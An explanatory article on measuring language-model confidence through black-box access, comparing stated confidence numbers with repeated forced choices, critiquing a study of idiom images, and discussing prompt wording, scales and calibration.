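# Verbalised confidence from black-box language models and its check against repeated forced choices

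## What can be measured when only a model's text is visible

A large language model is a neural network that replies to a prompt by continuing the text. Its replies can be wrong, so researchers have looked for ways to measure how confident the model is in each answer. Some methods use numbers from inside the network. Others use only the text of the reply, which is all that outsiders get from many commercial models.

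An evaluator with black-box access can send prompts and read replies, but cannot see the model's weights (its learned parameters), its activations (the intermediate values it computes) or the probabilities from which it produces text. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) noted that researchers face these limits with closed commercial services such as GPT-4, and compared methods that work within them. Two basic methods are to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, and to ask the same question many times and count the answers. It is not obvious how the two resulting figures should relate.

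### How a model produces text

Models read and write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how a model generates them. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, with higher logits for tokens that are more likely to come next. The network converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the program uses these probabilities to pick one token at random. It then adds that token to the text and feeds the longer text back in. After "Who directed Fight Club?" the program may pick "David" and then "Fincher", but another run of the same prompt may produce something else.

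A function called the softmax turns logits into probabilities, and a setting called temperature, written $T$, adjusts the result:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At $T = 1$ the formula gives the model's unadjusted probabilities. What a different temperature does is easiest to see in the ratio between two tokens:

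$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{(z_A - z_B)/T}$$

If A has the higher logit, the exponent grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero, and A's probability approaches 1. Division by zero is undefined, so software implements "temperature zero" by choosing the most probable token at every step. A high temperature brings the probabilities of all the tokens closer to equal.

An item is one question, pair of options or case for which the evaluator collects both the model's stated confidence and how often it makes each choice. One toy item serves as the example from here on. The model must say which of two rivers is longer, A or B, by replying with one letter. When the evaluator asks how confident it is in A, the model writes 85 out of 100. When the evaluator asks the question ten times without asking about confidence, the model picks A in 7 trials and B in 3.

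Suppose the probability of the letter A at $T = 1$ is 0.7, so that the odds are 7 to 3. Halving the temperature squares the odds, to 49 to 9, and raises A's probability to 0.84. At $T = 2$ it falls to 0.60, and at $T = 0.1$ it exceeds 0.999. Temperature changes these probabilities without changing the model's information about rivers. The arithmetic is this simple only when the letter is the first thing the model writes. If the model reasons in text before it answers, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and its effect on the final letter has no simple formula.

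### Three confidence signals

Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to its answer as the next piece of text. For multiple-choice questions, *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, uses option labels that are single tokens. It takes the model's scores for those labels at the point where the answer begins and applies the softmax to them alone. Longer answers need a rule for combining the probabilities of several tokens. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) use the geometric mean, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long.

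A token probability describes a piece of text in a context, so it is a limited guide to whether a claim is true. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though each word follows naturally from the ones before it. The probability also depends heavily on the context. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the text in front of it. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

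Verbalised confidence is a number the model writes, on a stated scale, to rate how sure it is or how well something fits. In the toy item, it is the 85. The number applies to the answer's meaning rather than its wording, which Xiong and colleagues count as an advantage over token probability. But the model produces "85" token by token, like any other text, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the number reflects a quantity the model has computed.

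Choice frequency is the share of repeated trials on the same item in which the model picks a given option. The trials in question are forced choices: the model must name one of the listed options and may not abstain or call it a tie. With $M$ trials,

$$f_A = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\{\text{trial } i \text{ yields } A\}$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The toy item gives $f_A = 7/10$. Xiong and colleagues use the same formula for open questions, where it measures how often fresh answers match an original one. Keeling and Street illustrate the reasoning behind it: a model that names David Fincher in 95 of 100 independent trials seems highly confident that he directed the film, whereas one that names him in 40, Sofia Coppola in 35 and Quentin Tarantino in 25 seems only moderately so.

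When the model answers immediately with a single letter, at $T = 1$ and under an unchanged prompt, the frequency of each choice estimates its token probability. The evaluator cannot see that probability directly, so estimating it requires extra requests. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) sorts confidence signals by access and cost. Its entries for these three signals are shown below, alongside the toy item.

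| Signal | Access needed | Cost per item | Toy item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | 1 request | Hidden |
| Verbalised confidence | Text only | 1 request | 85 out of 100 |
| Choice frequency | Text only | One request per trial | 7 out of 10 |

Providers decide whether outsiders can read token probabilities, and in late 2026 the newest proprietary models mostly do not return them. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* still describes an option that returns log probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, on models that support it. However, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove that option whenever the model reasons before replying, and reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced token probabilities as a new feature of Google's Gemini models. J_Kvt later asked on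 Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, and the reply was that this is intended for all 3.X models. Anthropic's *Create a Message* lists no parameter for token probabilities.

Providers are also restricting control over temperature. OpenAI's instruction for GPT-6 covers temperature as well as token probabilities. Google ignores the setting from Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards, and Anthropic returns an error if a developer changes it from the default on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8. Setting it can also produce an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Some models still accept it, including GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off. Anyone who can send a prompt can therefore measure verbalised confidence and choice frequency, but on many current models they have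 to collect both at the provider's chosen temperature.

### What it would mean for 85 and 0.7 to agree

One could require the stated confidence and the choice frequency to match in size. Read as a probability, 85 out of 100 is 0.85, which is 0.15 more than the observed 0.7. Ten trials are too few to establish that the two differ, since a model with a true probability of 0.85 of picking A would pick it seven times or fewer in about 18% of such runs. More trials would fix that, but the larger problem is that someone who is 85% sure that A is the longer river, and who wants to be right, answers A every time. We would expect a choice frequency of 0.85 only if the model randomised in proportion to its confidence, and it is not clear why it should. The frequency also depends on temperature. With the logits assumed above, the evaluator could raise it from 0.7 to 0.84, almost exactly the stated figure,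 by setting $T$ to 0.5, so a match in size would be weak evidence about the model.

A weaker requirement is that the two signals rank items in the same order, so that the model picks an option more often when it states a higher number for it. Checking this takes at least two items. If the model states 60 for A on a second item and picks A in 5 trials of 10, both signals rank that item below the toy item, since 60 is below 85 and 0.5 is below 0.7. The signals would disagree if the model picked A in 9 trials on the second item, because its pick rate would then be higher than the toy item's despite the lower stated number. Over many items, a rank correlation summarises these comparisons as one number between -1 and 1.

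For immediate one-letter answers, changing the temperature changes the probabilities of A across items but not their order, because the probability of A rises with the gap between the two logits at every temperature above zero. The observed counts can lose this order, because at low temperatures many items reach 10 out of 10 and can no longer be told apart. Changing the prompt can change the order itself. Kim and Kang measured how well token scores rank right answers above wrong ones, using the probability that a right answer gets the higher score, for which 0.5 is chance. This figure rose from 0.568 to 0.757 when they moved the same answers from the bare question to the original prompt. Stretching the scale would not have changed the figure, so the new context must have reordered the answers. If an evaluator asks for the confidence number under one prompt and the choices under another, the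 two may therefore disagree because of the prompts rather than any inconsistency in the model.

The strongest claim would be that both figures come from the same internal estimate of how likely A is, which the model expresses once as a number and once through its choices. If the two figures rank items in the same order, that is evidence for the claim, but not very strong evidence, because both could separately track something obvious about the item, such as how famous the rivers are. Disagreement is also ambiguous, since the 85 might reflect how people usually phrase their confidence, or the 7 out of 10 might partly reflect a bias toward the letter A.

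Researchers who can look inside open models have tested parts of the claim. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines Gemma, an open model from Google, at the line break just after its answer. Activations at that point accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence over and above what the answer's token probabilities could explain, so Gemma's stated number is not simply a readout of token probability. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares verbalised confidence, agreement among repeated samples and signals from inside the network across 30 combinations of experimental conditions, and concludes that the three are not interchangeable measures of one quantity. Agreement among samples had about twice the resolution of the stated number, meaning that it better separated answers with different chances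 of being right, but it took about ten times as much computation. This difference in resolution does not by itself rule out a shared source, since a coarse instrument and a fine one can measure the same thing, but it is a reason not to assume one.

### What to compare a confidence figure with

Most research on confidence compares the model's stated number with the truth, rather than with the model's own choices as above. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the rate of being correct. A stated confidence of 85% could be reasonable whether or not A is really the longer river, so the evaluator has to gather all the answers given at 85% and check whether about 85% of them are correct. A common summary, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy over the bins. Xiong and colleagues tested models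 from 2023 and earlier and found that stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, well above accuracy.

A model's stated confidence can be consistent with its choices without being calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. A model with a firm false belief about the rivers might state 100 for B and pick B in all ten trials, so its confidence would match its choices even though every choice was wrong. A model that answers 70% of all questions correctly could write 70 after every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but its numbers would all be the same, so they could not be ranked for comparison with its choices.

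The remaining standard is human judgement. The evaluator could ask a hundred people which river is longer and compare the model's 85 with the share who say A. This is a poor substitute for looking up the lengths, but many questions have no answer to look up, such as which of two pictures better suits a phrase or which of two replies is more polite. For these, human judgement may be the only outside standard, and a model can depart from it even when its stated numbers and its choices agree with each other.

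Checking verbalised confidence against repeated forced choices compares the model only with itself. The check can therefore be used on items without an answer key or a panel of judges, but a model can also do well on it while being wrong about every item.

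## A published example: stated scores and ten forced choices on images of idioms

Wei He (2026), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, compared stated scores with repeated forced choices on two proprietary models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The study is about idioms rather than confidence. It tests whether models that handle both text and images favour the literal meaning of phrases such as "night owl", which can mean a bird or a person who stays up late, and whether simpler pictures weaken that preference. With black-box access, a preference has to be measured from the model's text. The paper bases its results on scores the models state and checks them with forced choices.

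### The pictures and the formulas

The phrases and original pictures come from AdMIRe, a dataset that Pickard, Villavicencio and colleagues describe in *SemEval-2025 Task 1* (2025). It contains 100 English noun compounds that make sense both literally and as idioms. For each compound, native speakers described five scenes: one strongly and one mildly figurative, one strongly and one mildly literal, and one unrelated. The image generator Midjourney then turned the descriptions into detailed, cartoon-like pictures. Wei He used a Google image model to redraw them as icons with flat shapes, thick outlines, no background and at most four colours. Three annotators looked at four candidate icons at a time and rejected the whole batch if none kept the intended meaning. The resulting set of 1,000 icons is called DIVA.

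Each item in the main measurement consists of a compound $t$ and only two pictures, the strongly literal $v_{lit}$ and the strongly idiomatic $v_{id}$. The model receives the compound without a surrounding sentence, so neither reading is the correct one, and the paper treats no preference as the ideal result.

GPT-5 and Claude write a number $\gamma$ from 0 to 100 for how well a picture $v$ fits the compound, at temperature 0. Dividing by 100 gives the score:

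$$S_{conf}(v,t) = \frac{\gamma}{100}$$

The paper calls this number self-reported confidence, but it is a rating of fit and not a probability. A model that gives the owl 90 can also give the late-night worker 90. Two further quantities compare the pictures. The signed bias $b$ is positive when the literal picture scores higher, and the gap $\Delta$ is the size of the difference regardless of direction:

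$$b(t) = S(v_{lit},t) - S(v_{id},t), \qquad \Delta(t) = |b(t)|$$

The paper's worked example uses InternVL3 on the idiom "night owl". The detailed literal picture scores 0.92 and the idiomatic one 0.55, so $b$ and $\Delta$ are both 0.37. On the icons, the scores are about 0.68 and 0.61, and the gap falls to 0.07. Because InternVL3 is an open model, its scores come from the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" rather than from a number it writes, but $b$ and $\Delta$ are calculated the same way.

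For the check, GPT-5 and Claude had to choose one of the two pictures, ten times per item. A picture's choice frequency, $S_{closed}(v,t)$, is the number of trials in which the model chose it, divided by ten.

### The results

| | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap $\Delta$, detailed pictures | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| Mean gap $\Delta$, icons | 0.021 | 0.028 |
| Median bias $b$, detailed pictures | +0.058 | +0.064 |
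| Median bias $b$, icons | +0.014 | +0.019 |
| Rank correlation of $S_{conf}$ with $S_{closed}$ | 0.82 | 0.79 |

GPT-5's two scores differed by an average of 6.5 points out of 100 on the detailed pictures and 2.1 on the icons. The median bias is positive throughout, so both models typically scored the literal picture higher. The rank correlations are high, and Wei He takes them to confirm that the gaps are consistent with the models' choices, although a rank correlation compares only the order of values, not their size.

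A small gap could mean that the model treats both pictures as equally suitable, or that it outputs 85 for almost any picture. A separate task in the paper helps to distinguish these explanations. Given a description of the intended sense, the proprietary models picked the right picture out of five 78.5% of the time with detailed pictures and 91.3% with icons. They can evidently tell the icons apart, but this task also uses choices, so it does not establish that the stated scores reflect the differences the models can detect.

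The reported spread of the gaps is puzzling. GPT-5's gaps on the detailed pictures have a standard deviation of 0.011 across 200 items, or about one point on the 100-point scale, so the items would differ too little to rank them well. For InternVL3 the mean is 0.138 and the standard deviation 0.021, which puts the gap of 0.37 for "night owl" eleven standard deviations above the mean. One item that far out would account for about 60% of the variance among 200 items. Perhaps the example is idealised, or the standard deviations measure something other than the spread between items.

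The paper also compares the models' gaps with human judgement. Three annotators, who did not know the models' scores, rated the "idiomatic alignment" of 200 pictures from 1 to 5. The human gap for each of the 100 compounds is the difference between the mean ratings of its two pictures. These gaps had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the proprietary models' gaps. The 0.82 and 0.79 instead relate the scores of individual pictures to how often the same model chose them.

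It is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because $\Delta$ has no sign. People rating how well a picture expresses an idiom will presumably rate the idiomatic picture higher, whereas the models tended to score the literal picture higher. The sizes of the two gaps could therefore be correlated even if people and models favoured opposite pictures. A correlation between human ratings and $b$ would have shown whether they did, but the paper does not report one.

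### What the paper leaves out

The gaps of 0.065 and 0.021 are differences between confidence scores that GPT-5 stated, not between the rates at which it chose the pictures. The method section calls the stated score "the primary signal" and uses the forced choices to validate it, and the results table labels the figures for proprietary models as confidence scores. The introduction could mislead readers about this because it describes the measure for proprietary models as the frequency of repeated forced choices.

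The paper does not print the prompts for the score or the forced choice. Its appendix gives only the instructions for drawing the icons. Asking "How well does this picture fit the phrase?" could produce a different score from asking "How confident are you that this picture shows the phrase?" In the forced choice, asking for the "best" picture might lead to a different choice from asking for the "meaning".

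The paper also doesn't give the temperature of the forced choices. It reports temperature 0 for the stated scores, but says only that it "sampled" the ten choices. At temperature 0, the ten trials would be close to ten copies of one answer, while a higher temperature could reveal a divided preference. Even the stated setting is uncertain for GPT-5, because OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists temperature among the parameters that the model rejects. However, a developer's test in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* found that a chat variant accepted it.

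The order of the pictures is missing too, and it could greatly change the counts. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) calls position bias, a preference for whichever option appears in a particular place, the most discussed failure of models used as judges. Suppose a model always picks the first picture, whatever it shows. If the literal picture always comes first, the model chooses it 10 times out of 10, which looks like a complete literal preference. If the order alternates, the model chooses it 5 times out of 10, which looks like indifference.

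In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) show how large such effects can be. They asked models to compare 1,120 pairs of written answers, then swapped the order and asked again. The second verdict was inconsistent with the first in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen model and 76.2% for a small Llama model. Some of these inconsistencies will be random variation rather than position bias. GPT-5, a stronger model, also gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, in which one model had written all the answers and their quality was similar. The study compared texts, but two pictures that suit an ambiguous phrase about equally well are also hard to choose between.

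The paper does not report how many pairs of values the correlations of 0.82 and 0.79 are based on, or whether those values come from the detailed pictures, the icons or both. The study's 200 items cover only 100 compounds, each appearing once for its literal sense and once for its idiomatic sense. Here the model receives only the bare compound, with no sentence to specify the sense, so on the detailed pictures the two items appear to be the same question asked twice.

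The paper reports no confidence interval either. If the calculation used 100 independent pairs, a standard approximation would put the 95% interval at about 0.74 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and 0.70 to 0.86 for Claude. On that assumption, the data do not establish that GPT-5's scores match its choices better than Claude's do.

The correlation also depends on whether literal and idiomatic pictures are pooled. If a model scored every literal picture 85 and every idiomatic picture 79, and always chose the literal one, the rank correlation across all the pictures would be 1, because the higher score always goes with the higher frequency. It could not be calculated for the literal pictures alone, because neither their scores nor their frequencies vary. The correlation of 1 would reflect a general preference for literal pictures and would not show which compounds the model finds more or less literal.

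### Rating one picture and choosing between two

The main difficulty, which better documentation would not remove, is that the two signals measure different things. The score, as the formula defines it, rates one picture against the phrase, while the forced choice compares that picture with another. The two choice frequencies for an item must sum to 1, because the model picks one of the two pictures in every trial, but the two scores can sum to anything from 0 to 2.

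In an invented example with two compounds, both pictures for the first are good, and the model gives the literal one 90 and the idiomatic one 88. Both pictures for the second are poor, and the scores are 40 and 38. The literal picture leads by two points each time, so a model whose choices depend on that lead might pick it in 7 trials out of 10 for both compounds. The two literal pictures would then have the same choice frequency even though their scores are fifty points apart. The same score can also go with different choice frequencies. A literal picture with a score of 80 might win every trial against a rival at 60 and lose every trial against a rival at 95.

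The model has not contradicted itself in either case. So even a perfectly consistent model could have a rank correlation well below 1 between $S_{conf}$ and $S_{closed}$, because the quality of the rival pictures varies. Comparing the literal picture's choice frequency with $b$ would be fairer, since both depend on the two pictures together. An evaluator could also show the model both pictures and ask how much better one fits than the other. The paper reports neither comparison.

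*TrustJudge* (2025) describes cases in which a model judging text gives a response a lower individual score than its rival but prefers it in a direct comparison. One possible reason is that individual ratings are too coarse. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), models rated single responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked whether the response that GPT-4 preferred had received a higher rating than its rival. It had in only 50.1% of pairs with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 16.9% with InternLM2.5 20B, largely because many ratings were tied. Most responses seem good when the model sees them alone, and a side-by-side comparison can bring out differences that the ratings miss. A 0-to-100 scale allows finer distinctions, but only if the model uses enough of the available values.

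Ten trials create a coarse scale of their own. Since the frequencies sum to 1, the gap between them is

$$|f_{lit} - f_{id}| = |2f_{lit} - 1|$$

where $f_{lit}$ and $f_{id}$ are the choice frequencies of the two pictures. A split of 5 to 5 gives a gap of 0, 6 to 4 gives 0.2, and so on through 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to 1. No other value is possible. A stated gap of 0.065 lies between the first two steps, so no single item could match it.

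The average gap over many items can take intermediate values, but chance pushes it upwards. A model with no preference that chose as if by tossing a fair coin would often split 6 to 4 or 7 to 3 by luck, and these splits would not cancel out because the gap ignores direction. The expected gap over ten tosses is about 0.25, nearly four times GPT-5's mean stated gap on the detailed pictures and almost twelve times its gap on the icons. If an indifferent model instead broke every tie by picking the first picture, and the order never changed, the gap would be 1 on every item. The paper does not report the gaps between choice frequencies, so readers cannot compare them with the stated ones.

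Wei He acknowledges some of these limits, describing the two signals in the appendix as capturing "related but not identical aspects of preference" and warning against comparing the size of $\Delta$ between types of model that use different scoring methods. Wei He also concedes in the limitations section that choice frequency "may still reflect instruction-following tendencies" and that models may "optimize for apparent preference rather than genuine semantic judgment". This caveat applies to the forced choices, which are supposed to check the stated scores. If both the score and the choice follow what the prompt seems to suggest, they can agree without either revealing much about how the model interprets the pictures.

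Anthropic retired one of the tested models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 30 November 2026 and recommends Sonnet 5.5 instead, according to its *Model deprecations* page. OpenAI will shut down the other, GPT-5, on 11 December and names GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. Researchers could repeat the procedure on the newer models with the published pictures, but they would have to write their own prompts. If the correlation then differed, the new wording could be the cause as easily as the new model.

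## Asking for the number: the question, the wording and the scale

An evaluator writing a confidence prompt has to decide what the number describes, what scale to use, whether the model may reason first, and whether to ask for the number with the choice or separately. Published studies differ on all four, and some of their results depend on these decisions.

### What the number describes

Someone who is 85% sure that river A is longer than river B, and so picks A every time, should say 85 if we ask how likely A is to be longer, but 100 if we ask how likely they are to pick A again. If we ask how well A fits the question, no number is obviously right. A prompt for only "your confidence from 0 to 100" doesn't specify which of these questions the model should answer.

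Even a prompt about correctness can mean several things. The prompt in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) asks for a yes-or-no answer with reasons, then for separate percentage probabilities that the answer, the underlying facts and the reasoning are correct. These three can differ because a model can reach a right answer from a false fact. Xiong and colleagues explained in all their prompts that confidence means how likely the model thinks its answer is to be true.

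In a forced choice, "your answer" means whichever option the model has just picked, but a choice frequency belongs to a fixed option. If the model picks B and writes 70, the evaluator has to convert this to 30 for A before comparing it with how often the model picks A. The conversion assumes that the model's numbers for A and B would add up to 100, but they may not. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked six open models about each of the four options in multiple-choice questions, one option at a time. Only one option was correct, so the four confidences should have added up to 100%, but the average total ranged from about 135% to 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence and presented the answer. Asking about A every time is safer because it avoids the conversion.

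### The prompts of 2023

Two groups set the pattern for later work in 2023. Tian and colleagues, in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked models for a single guess and a number between 0 and 1 for how likely that guess was to be right. Kim and Kang, who reuse the prompt, report that Tian's group found these stated probabilities better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling answers. Xiong and colleagues then compared five kinds of prompt, one of which they took from Tian's group:

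| Prompt | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Plain | Give an answer and a confidence |
| Step by step | Reason in text, then give an answer and a confidence |
| Self-probing | Rate, in a new chat, an answer from an earlier chat |
| Multi-step | Break the problem into steps, rate each step, then answer |
| Top-k (Tian's group) | Give several guesses, with a probability for each |

The last three were attempts to reduce overconfidence. Self-probing is based on the observation that people find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. The top-k prompt makes the model consider alternatives before it gives a high number. In the multi-step method, the evaluator multiplies the confidences for the separate steps, so five steps at 95% give an overall confidence of 77%. This usually lowers an inflated number, but it also lowers confidence in any answer that takes many steps, whether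 or not the model is likely to be wrong.

With the plain prompt, the models were overconfident and mostly wrote multiples of five. The other prompts reduced the overconfidence, but less so in more capable models. They improved calibration more than the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which remained difficult. Better calibration is the less useful improvement for a comparison with forced choices. Subtracting 20 points from every number, for example, might correct a model's overconfidence but would leave the items in the same order.

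### The scale, and why most of it goes unused

Saturation is severe in small open models. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, preregistered the hypotheses and the analysis. Seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered 524 trivia questions at temperature zero, with a one-line instruction to add their confidence as a percentage. On average, 91.7% of the answers had a confidence of 95 or more. The figure was 72.4% for the least saturated model and 96.8% for the most. Two models never gave a confidence below 50 in more than 500 answers.

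These numbers carried a little information about which answers were right. The probability that a right answer got a higher number than a wrong one ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, where 0.5 is chance, but this ranking depended on the small share of answers below the ceiling. When Cacioli averaged the numbers from all seven models for each question, the averages had a correlation of 0.50 with the question's difficulty, so the models had some relevant information that was mostly missing from their individual numbers.

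A second experiment gives similar evidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Cacioli examined Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximal confidence for 97.7% of its answers. Its stated numbers scored 0.554 on the same ranking measure, while a simple classifier using the model's activations scored 0.805. Cacioli then generated ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions and trained the model to state a number based on how many of the ten were correct. The preregistered version failed because it left out questions that the model usually got wrong, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence targets. After Cacioli restored those questions, the score of the stated numbers on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. This result was exploratory, and the trained model almost always stated either 5 or 95, but it suggests that saturation comes partly from how the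 model expresses confidence, which training can change.

Cacioli replaced the percentage with ten verbal classes, such as "unlikely" or "almost certain", which might avoid the habit of writing 95. Accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models, though at least four of those five had previously answered most questions correctly. The wording probably caused the drop, because the instruction asked the models to classify their confidence in "the answer above" but came before the question. Many models may have named a class instead of answering. This was a failure of one prompt, so it is weak evidence about verbal classes in general.

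Frontier models also give the same few confidence numbers repeatedly, though their numbers are more informative. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models on knowledge questions, mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions. Gemini gave exactly 100 for 68.4% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2's most common number was 95, which it gave for 42.1% of its answers, and 85% of those were right. The three most common numbers covered 92.1% of Gemini's answers and 85.3% of GPT-5.2's. Even so, the chance that a right answer got a higher number than a wrong one was 0.79 for Gemini and 0.88 for GPT-5.2. The many tied numbers limit what a rank correlation can show.

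Dai and Wang also changed the scale and measured how much of the available information about correctness the numbers captured, with 1 as the ideal. Every model did better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100: GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini from 0.74 to 0.79. All of them did worst on a scale from 0 to 5. The 0-to-20 scale might lose little information partly because 94.2% of GPT-5.2's numbers on the 0-to-100 scale were already multiples of five, and there are 21 of those, as many as there are whole numbers from 0 to 20.

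The size of the gain is less certain. The measure counts a number as high if it is above a fixed cut-off, such as 90% of the way up the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, only 10 is above that cut-off, while on the longer scale every number from 91 to 100 is. Part of the difference between scales could therefore come from where the cut-off falls.

Unusual scales did more harm. When the lowest permitted number was 60, the models still gave numbers near the top instead of using the whole range, and GPT-5.2's score fell to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, 8.6% of GPT-5.2's numbers and 18.3% of Gemini's were well outside the permitted range. An evaluator cannot make a model draw finer distinctions just by changing the end points.

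### Whether the model may reason first

Reasoning can improve a model's answer, but it also changes what the model is rating. A confidence score given after a long argument may depend on how convincing the argument looks.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, gave models sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which labels many of its findings with a level of confidence. They hid the label and asked the models to predict it. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident as they let it reason longer. However, the task was to guess how confident the experts were, so the result may not carry over to a model's confidence in its own answers.

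In Cacioli's trivia experiment, one model trained to reason before answering had lower confidence when its reasoning was longer. The correlation was -0.41, or -0.36 after adjusting for question difficulty. This need not contradict Lacombe's result, because Lacombe's group varied the amount of reasoning on the same sentences, whereas Cacioli compared different questions, and lower confidence is often warranted on questions that take a model longer.

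For a check against immediate choices, it makes sense to treat reasoning the same way in both prompts, either forbidding it or allowing it. With some current models, the evaluator can only forbid visible reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, for example, always reasons before it replies, so an instruction to write only a number shortens the reply but doesn't remove the reasoning.

### With the choice or in a separate request

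Asking for the choice and the number in one reply takes only one query, but the model may give a number that merely justifies its choice. Suppose the evaluator does this ten times for the two rivers. The model writes "A" and then 85 in seven trials, and "B" and then 85 in the other three. Each number refers to the letter before it, so the implied confidence in A is 85 in seven trials and 15 in three. The model seems sure every time, even though its answers contradict each other.

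Averaging the ten numbers doesn't solve the problem. If the model always writes 85 for the river it has just picked, its average implied confidence in A is

$$85f_A + 15(1-f_A) = 15 + 70f_A$$

where $f_A$ is the frequency with which it picks A. For the toy item this gives 64. The average rises whenever $f_A$ rises, so over many items it would put them in exactly the same order as the choice frequencies. The rank correlation would be perfect even though the model had written 85 every single time. All the information would come from the letters.

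There is good evidence that a visible answer raises confidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that models are more confident in an earlier answer when they can see it in the context, and calls this a choice-supportive bias. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether it matters whose answer it appears to be by showing models a question with an answer placed in either the model's turn or the user's. Across the six open models, average confidence on general-knowledge questions was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 18.1 percentage points when the model gave a percentage and by 26.8 points when it chose from seven verbal classes. GPT-5.2, the only frontier model in the study, showed smaller increases of 11.2 and 22.2 points.

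The researchers had planted these answers, using all four options for each question, including ones the model would not have picked. So the increase cannot come from the model remembering good reasons for its choice. The researchers suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that it was confident in that answer. The wording may also contribute a little, since one version asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

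When confidence is requested separately, the model can be shown its earlier answer in a new chat, as in Xiong's self-probing prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting that answer as the user's, which reduced overconfidence. For comparison with choice frequency, however, it is better to leave out the model's choice and ask about a fixed option. The model then cannot use the number to justify a letter it has already written, although a model that reasons silently might still settle on an answer before it writes the number.

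The following prompt puts these decisions together for the river item:

> River A: [name]
>
> River B: [name]
>
> How likely is it that river A is longer than river B? Reply with a whole number from 0 to 100. Use 0 if A is certainly not longer, 50 if each river is equally likely to be longer, and 100 if A is certainly longer. Write only the number, without reasoning or explanation.

The evaluator sends the confidence question in a new conversation that contains none of the model's choices. The forced-choice prompt can begin with the same two lines as the confidence question and end with "Which river is longer? Reply with A or B only." Only the request then differs between the two prompts.

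The prompt keeps the 0-to-100 scale because its numbers are easy to read as probabilities, though a 0-to-20 scale would also be reasonable, given Dai and Wang's results. It also helps to ask, in another new conversation, how likely B is to be longer. The two numbers should add up to about 100. A total of 160 would suggest that the model tends to give a high number to whichever option the question mentions.

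The question needs more changes when there is no correct answer. For two pictures of an idiom, the evaluator could ask what percentage of native speakers would choose picture A. The number then has a definite meaning, but it is a prediction about people, which may differ from the model's own preference.

### How much the wording matters

The most direct test of wording on frontier models is small. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2026) put 100 factual questions to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with two versions of the confidence request. One told the model to rate its confidence in the answer between 0 and 1, and the other told it to accompany the answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores, which measures how closely they follow a straight line, was 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude. With web search on, it was 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.86 for Claude.

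Kale rightly takes this as evidence that the scores are reasonably stable. But the two versions are nearly synonymous, and a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 still leaves about a quarter of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other. Some of that could be ordinary variation between runs, which Kale could have estimated by repeating the same wording. The correlation also can't detect a general shift, since it would be 1 if the second version had simply added ten points to every score.

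Dai and Wang tried larger changes on GPT-5.2. Telling the model to act as a well-calibrated forecaster made almost no difference to how well its confidence numbers tracked correctness. Reversing the labels at the ends of the scale made the numbers slightly less informative.

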